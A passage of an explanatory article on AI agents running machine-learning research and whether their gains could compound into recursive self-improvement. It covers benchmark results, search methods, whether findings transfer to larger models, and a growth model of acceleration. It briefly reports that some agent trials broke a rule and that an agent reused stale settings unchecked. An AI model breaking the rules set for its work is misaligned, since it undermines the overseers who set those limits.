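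Zhong and colleagues also observed that agents explored widely at first and then spent hours fine-tuning whatever had worked. To counter this, they wrote three sets of instructions, which they call skills. One tells the agent to read the scientific literature and favour bold ideas, another helps it use its processors efficiently, and the third has it check every hour whether it is only adjusting settings. The table shows relative improvements for some of the benchmarks. The medians are calculated from the published results.

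| Benchmark | Opus | Opus with skills | Codex | Codex with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 64.4% | 91.0% | 4.6% | −12.8% |
| Mars-Bench (pictures of Mars) | 46.4% | 61.4% | 7.6% | 42.7% |
| MassSpecGym (identifying molecules) | 7.6% | 39.5% | 14.2% | 23.0% |
| ProteinGym (effects of mutations) | 0.3% | 0.4% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| LITHOS (identifying minerals) | −3.8% | 7.0% | 4.8% | −10.0% |
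| Mean of all 20 | 10.4% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Median of all 20 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 5.5% |

PFDelta's error measure follows from Kirchhoff's laws, which govern electric circuits. With the skills, Opus used this fact to train a network on that measure without labelled answers, then refined the network's predictions with the physical equations.

The skills nearly doubled the average gains but raised the medians by only about half. The researchers designed the skills after studying agents on these same benchmarks, so a fairer test would use new benchmarks. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models had the two highest averages, although the researchers warn against reading those averages as a ranking.

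Whether the improvements compound depends more on who wrote the skills than on the ranking. People noticed how the agents were failing and wrote the instructions that made them better researchers, so the agents improved scientific models but not their own way of doing research.

### Diminishing returns over 900 trials

A shared record can let one agent's discovery help the next. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave specialist agents separate areas, such as model design or training data, and let each see what the others had tried. Nobody intervened after the start. In three main runs with 1,197 trials, the agents kept 45 improvements. Another 592 trials ran properly without improving the score, and the rest crashed or broke a rule.

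In one run, the agents improved a small language model's score on a set of general tests by 38.7%. A systems specialist had found that the code used a slow method for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates words to one another. Fixing this let the model train on more text within the same time limit. Later trials used the faster code, so the improvement compounded on a small scale. Part of the gain may come from a poor match between the starting program and the team's hardware, which would make the starting score easier to beat.

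On CIFAR-10, the agents reduced the time needed to train a network to 96% accuracy by 4.6%. In the third task, they had to train the best possible language model in ten minutes and fit it into 16 megabytes. The researchers compared several arrangements on this task, scoring them in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Arrangement | Trials | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 1.0810 |
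| No shared record | 200 | 1.0774 |
| One general agent | 200 | 1.0754 |
| Ten general agents | 200 | 1.0745 |
| Ten specialists | 200 | 1.0731 |
| Ten specialists, same run continued | 900 | 1.0722 |

Agents that could learn from earlier trials gained more than agents that couldn't, which supports the idea that discoveries help later research. Each arrangement has only one reported run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

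The last two rows show how quickly the returns fell. The first 200 trials lowered the score by 0.0079, and the next 700 lowered it by only a further 0.0009. The average later trial gained about one-thirtieth as much as the average early one. By the later trials, the agents had accumulated more knowledge but had fewer improvements left to find. Ning and colleagues report that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer was.

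Some of this slowdown may come from how agents search. Karpathy's agent always builds on the best version so far, so it can get stuck in one direction. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead kept several good programs, including ones with lower memory use or unusual designs, and let the agent combine ideas from two of them. On Karpathy's task, the original agent soon stopped improving, while all three versions of GEAR kept improving and reached better scores within about 100 experiments.

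The best version of GEAR could also rewrite the program that decides what to try next. This comes closer to a self-improving loop than anything in AGENT4SCI, because the agent can make its future searches more productive. But the language model inside the agent stays the same, and the evidence comes from one small task.

### From small models to larger ones

Agents can run hundreds of experiments only if each one takes little compute. Their discoveries will speed up research on leading models only if the gains also appear in larger models and longer training runs.

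According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy's agent spent about two days on a 12-layer model, tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* also reports that he applied the changes to the larger model, where they cut the time it took to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

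A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in another project, and that it had then added new design features instead of only tuning settings. A person had again improved the search by suggesting where to look.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 since 2019. At that average rate, the two rounds together equal about two and a half months of progress. That is notable for a small experiment, but Karpathy's project was his own, and the comparison doesn't show that an agent could keep up the pace.

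*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) took programs that agents had found in ten-minute training runs and trained them for an hour. After 30 minutes, one program reached a score that the reference program needed about 46 minutes to match, but the programs' advantages did not last indefinitely. In another test, agents could choose from a library of earlier discoveries, and the resulting model had 2.8% lower training loss for the same amount of compute. This supports reusing old discoveries, although it measures the model's quality, not how quickly the agents found it.

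Some findings reverse in a new setting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first worked on a network with 5.8 million parameters, where removing mixup, a technique that blends training pictures, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. When the agent moved to a network with 22 million parameters, adding mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The task had also changed from 10 classes to 100, so the reversal may not be due to size alone. The agent reused its old settings on the larger network and didn't check them until a person told it to.

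Human researchers have made similar mistakes. Advice from 2020 on balancing model size against the amount of text was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. The better balance in Gundlach's analysis corrected that advice. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments alone can't show whether a finding will hold at a larger scale. Someone has to run larger ones, which remain expensive however quickly agents propose ideas.

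A loop that keeps only what works in five minutes on a small model makes the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice: it discards any invention whose advantage appears later. According to Gundlach, the transformer's largest benefits were of this kind. Even a correct metric may not prevent this mistake, and sometimes the metric fails too. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an agent loop found that gains on its development score did not carry over to the external target.

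### A simple model of acceleration and fade-out

Whether a loop accelerates depends on a race between better research and harder problems. A simplified version of an economic growth model by Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, makes this precise. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the effective amount of research effort. The growth rate of efficiency is

g = R / A^β

where β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

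Suppose more efficient algorithms also lead to better AI researchers, so that R = A^k. The growth rate is then A^(k − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − k) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β is 1, that the first doubling takes a year, and that the number of people and the amount of hardware stay fixed.

| Strength of feedback | Years for each of the first five doublings | Total |
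|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no help from AI) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 years |
| k = 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, 4 | 11.2 years |
| k = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 years |
| k = 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | 2.8 years |

With k at 0.5, research is much faster than it would be without AI, but progress still slows over time. With k at 1.5, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Under the model, infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than three and a half years, so something outside the model would eventually stop them.

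In the fading case, a field can still appear to grow steadily, because increases in people and hardware can make up for the growing difficulty. A steady rise in capability is therefore weak evidence about k unless researchers also measure how fast those inputs are growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to reach a similar conclusion, that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself and that a system can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it accelerate.

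### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

return to research × extra effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The condition then becomes

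1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

To compare this with experience, the researchers used two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

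ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. In the simple model, this corresponds to a k of 0.56. If people and hardware stopped increasing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last. To meet the condition, the staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be an overestimate. Research depends on hardware for experiments as well as people's time. Staff reports are also a poor basis for the estimate, since the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

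The conclusion that today's feedback is too weak also depends on the return to research, which researchers know only roughly. Cunningham's team assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for all of training, not only pretraining. With that estimate and the same growth in inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7% per point, so the staff's 9% would be enough for acceleration. With the 1.5-fold annual gain that the team cites for small models, the threshold would be about 42%.

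A different calculation gives some support to that conclusion. If laboratories spend efficiently, the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much those AI researchers contribute. Given an older estimate of how far better models can substitute for more copies of a model, this share would have to be at least about half to meet the 15% condition. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI researchers is still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

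The feedback from these improvements to later research may not stay weak. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. The models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both companies are reporting on their own products, but Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably growing stronger.

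### Whether a burst of progress would last

Even a loop that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, total compute falls to

0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

of its former level, a 1.8-fold gain. Even an infinite improvement would give only a twofold gain. The attention fix in Ning's study had a limit of this kind, because once the code used the hardware well, agents couldn't repeat the improvement.

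Agents do best where they can measure a result quickly, so they may speed up research with quickly measurable results far more than other research. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe how AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other economically useful work.

Gundlach and colleagues expect computing power to be a serious limit. If the largest efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, a shortage of energy or chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs, and would make such gains harder to discover. But greater capability can bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This economic loop is slower, but it could keep progress going when better algorithms alone would not.

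Researchers also disagree about how much a data shortage would limit progress. Patel and Han's results suggest that progress could stall if good text runs out and synthetic text can't replace it, although they say they have no particular reason to expect this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looked for a shortage that would stop progress from accelerating and concluded that data would probably only slow it down.

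The forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary just as widely. In August 2025, the median expert put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) put it at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress.

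Laboratories could narrow the disagreement by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measuring how much progress each team makes. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of some of the human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
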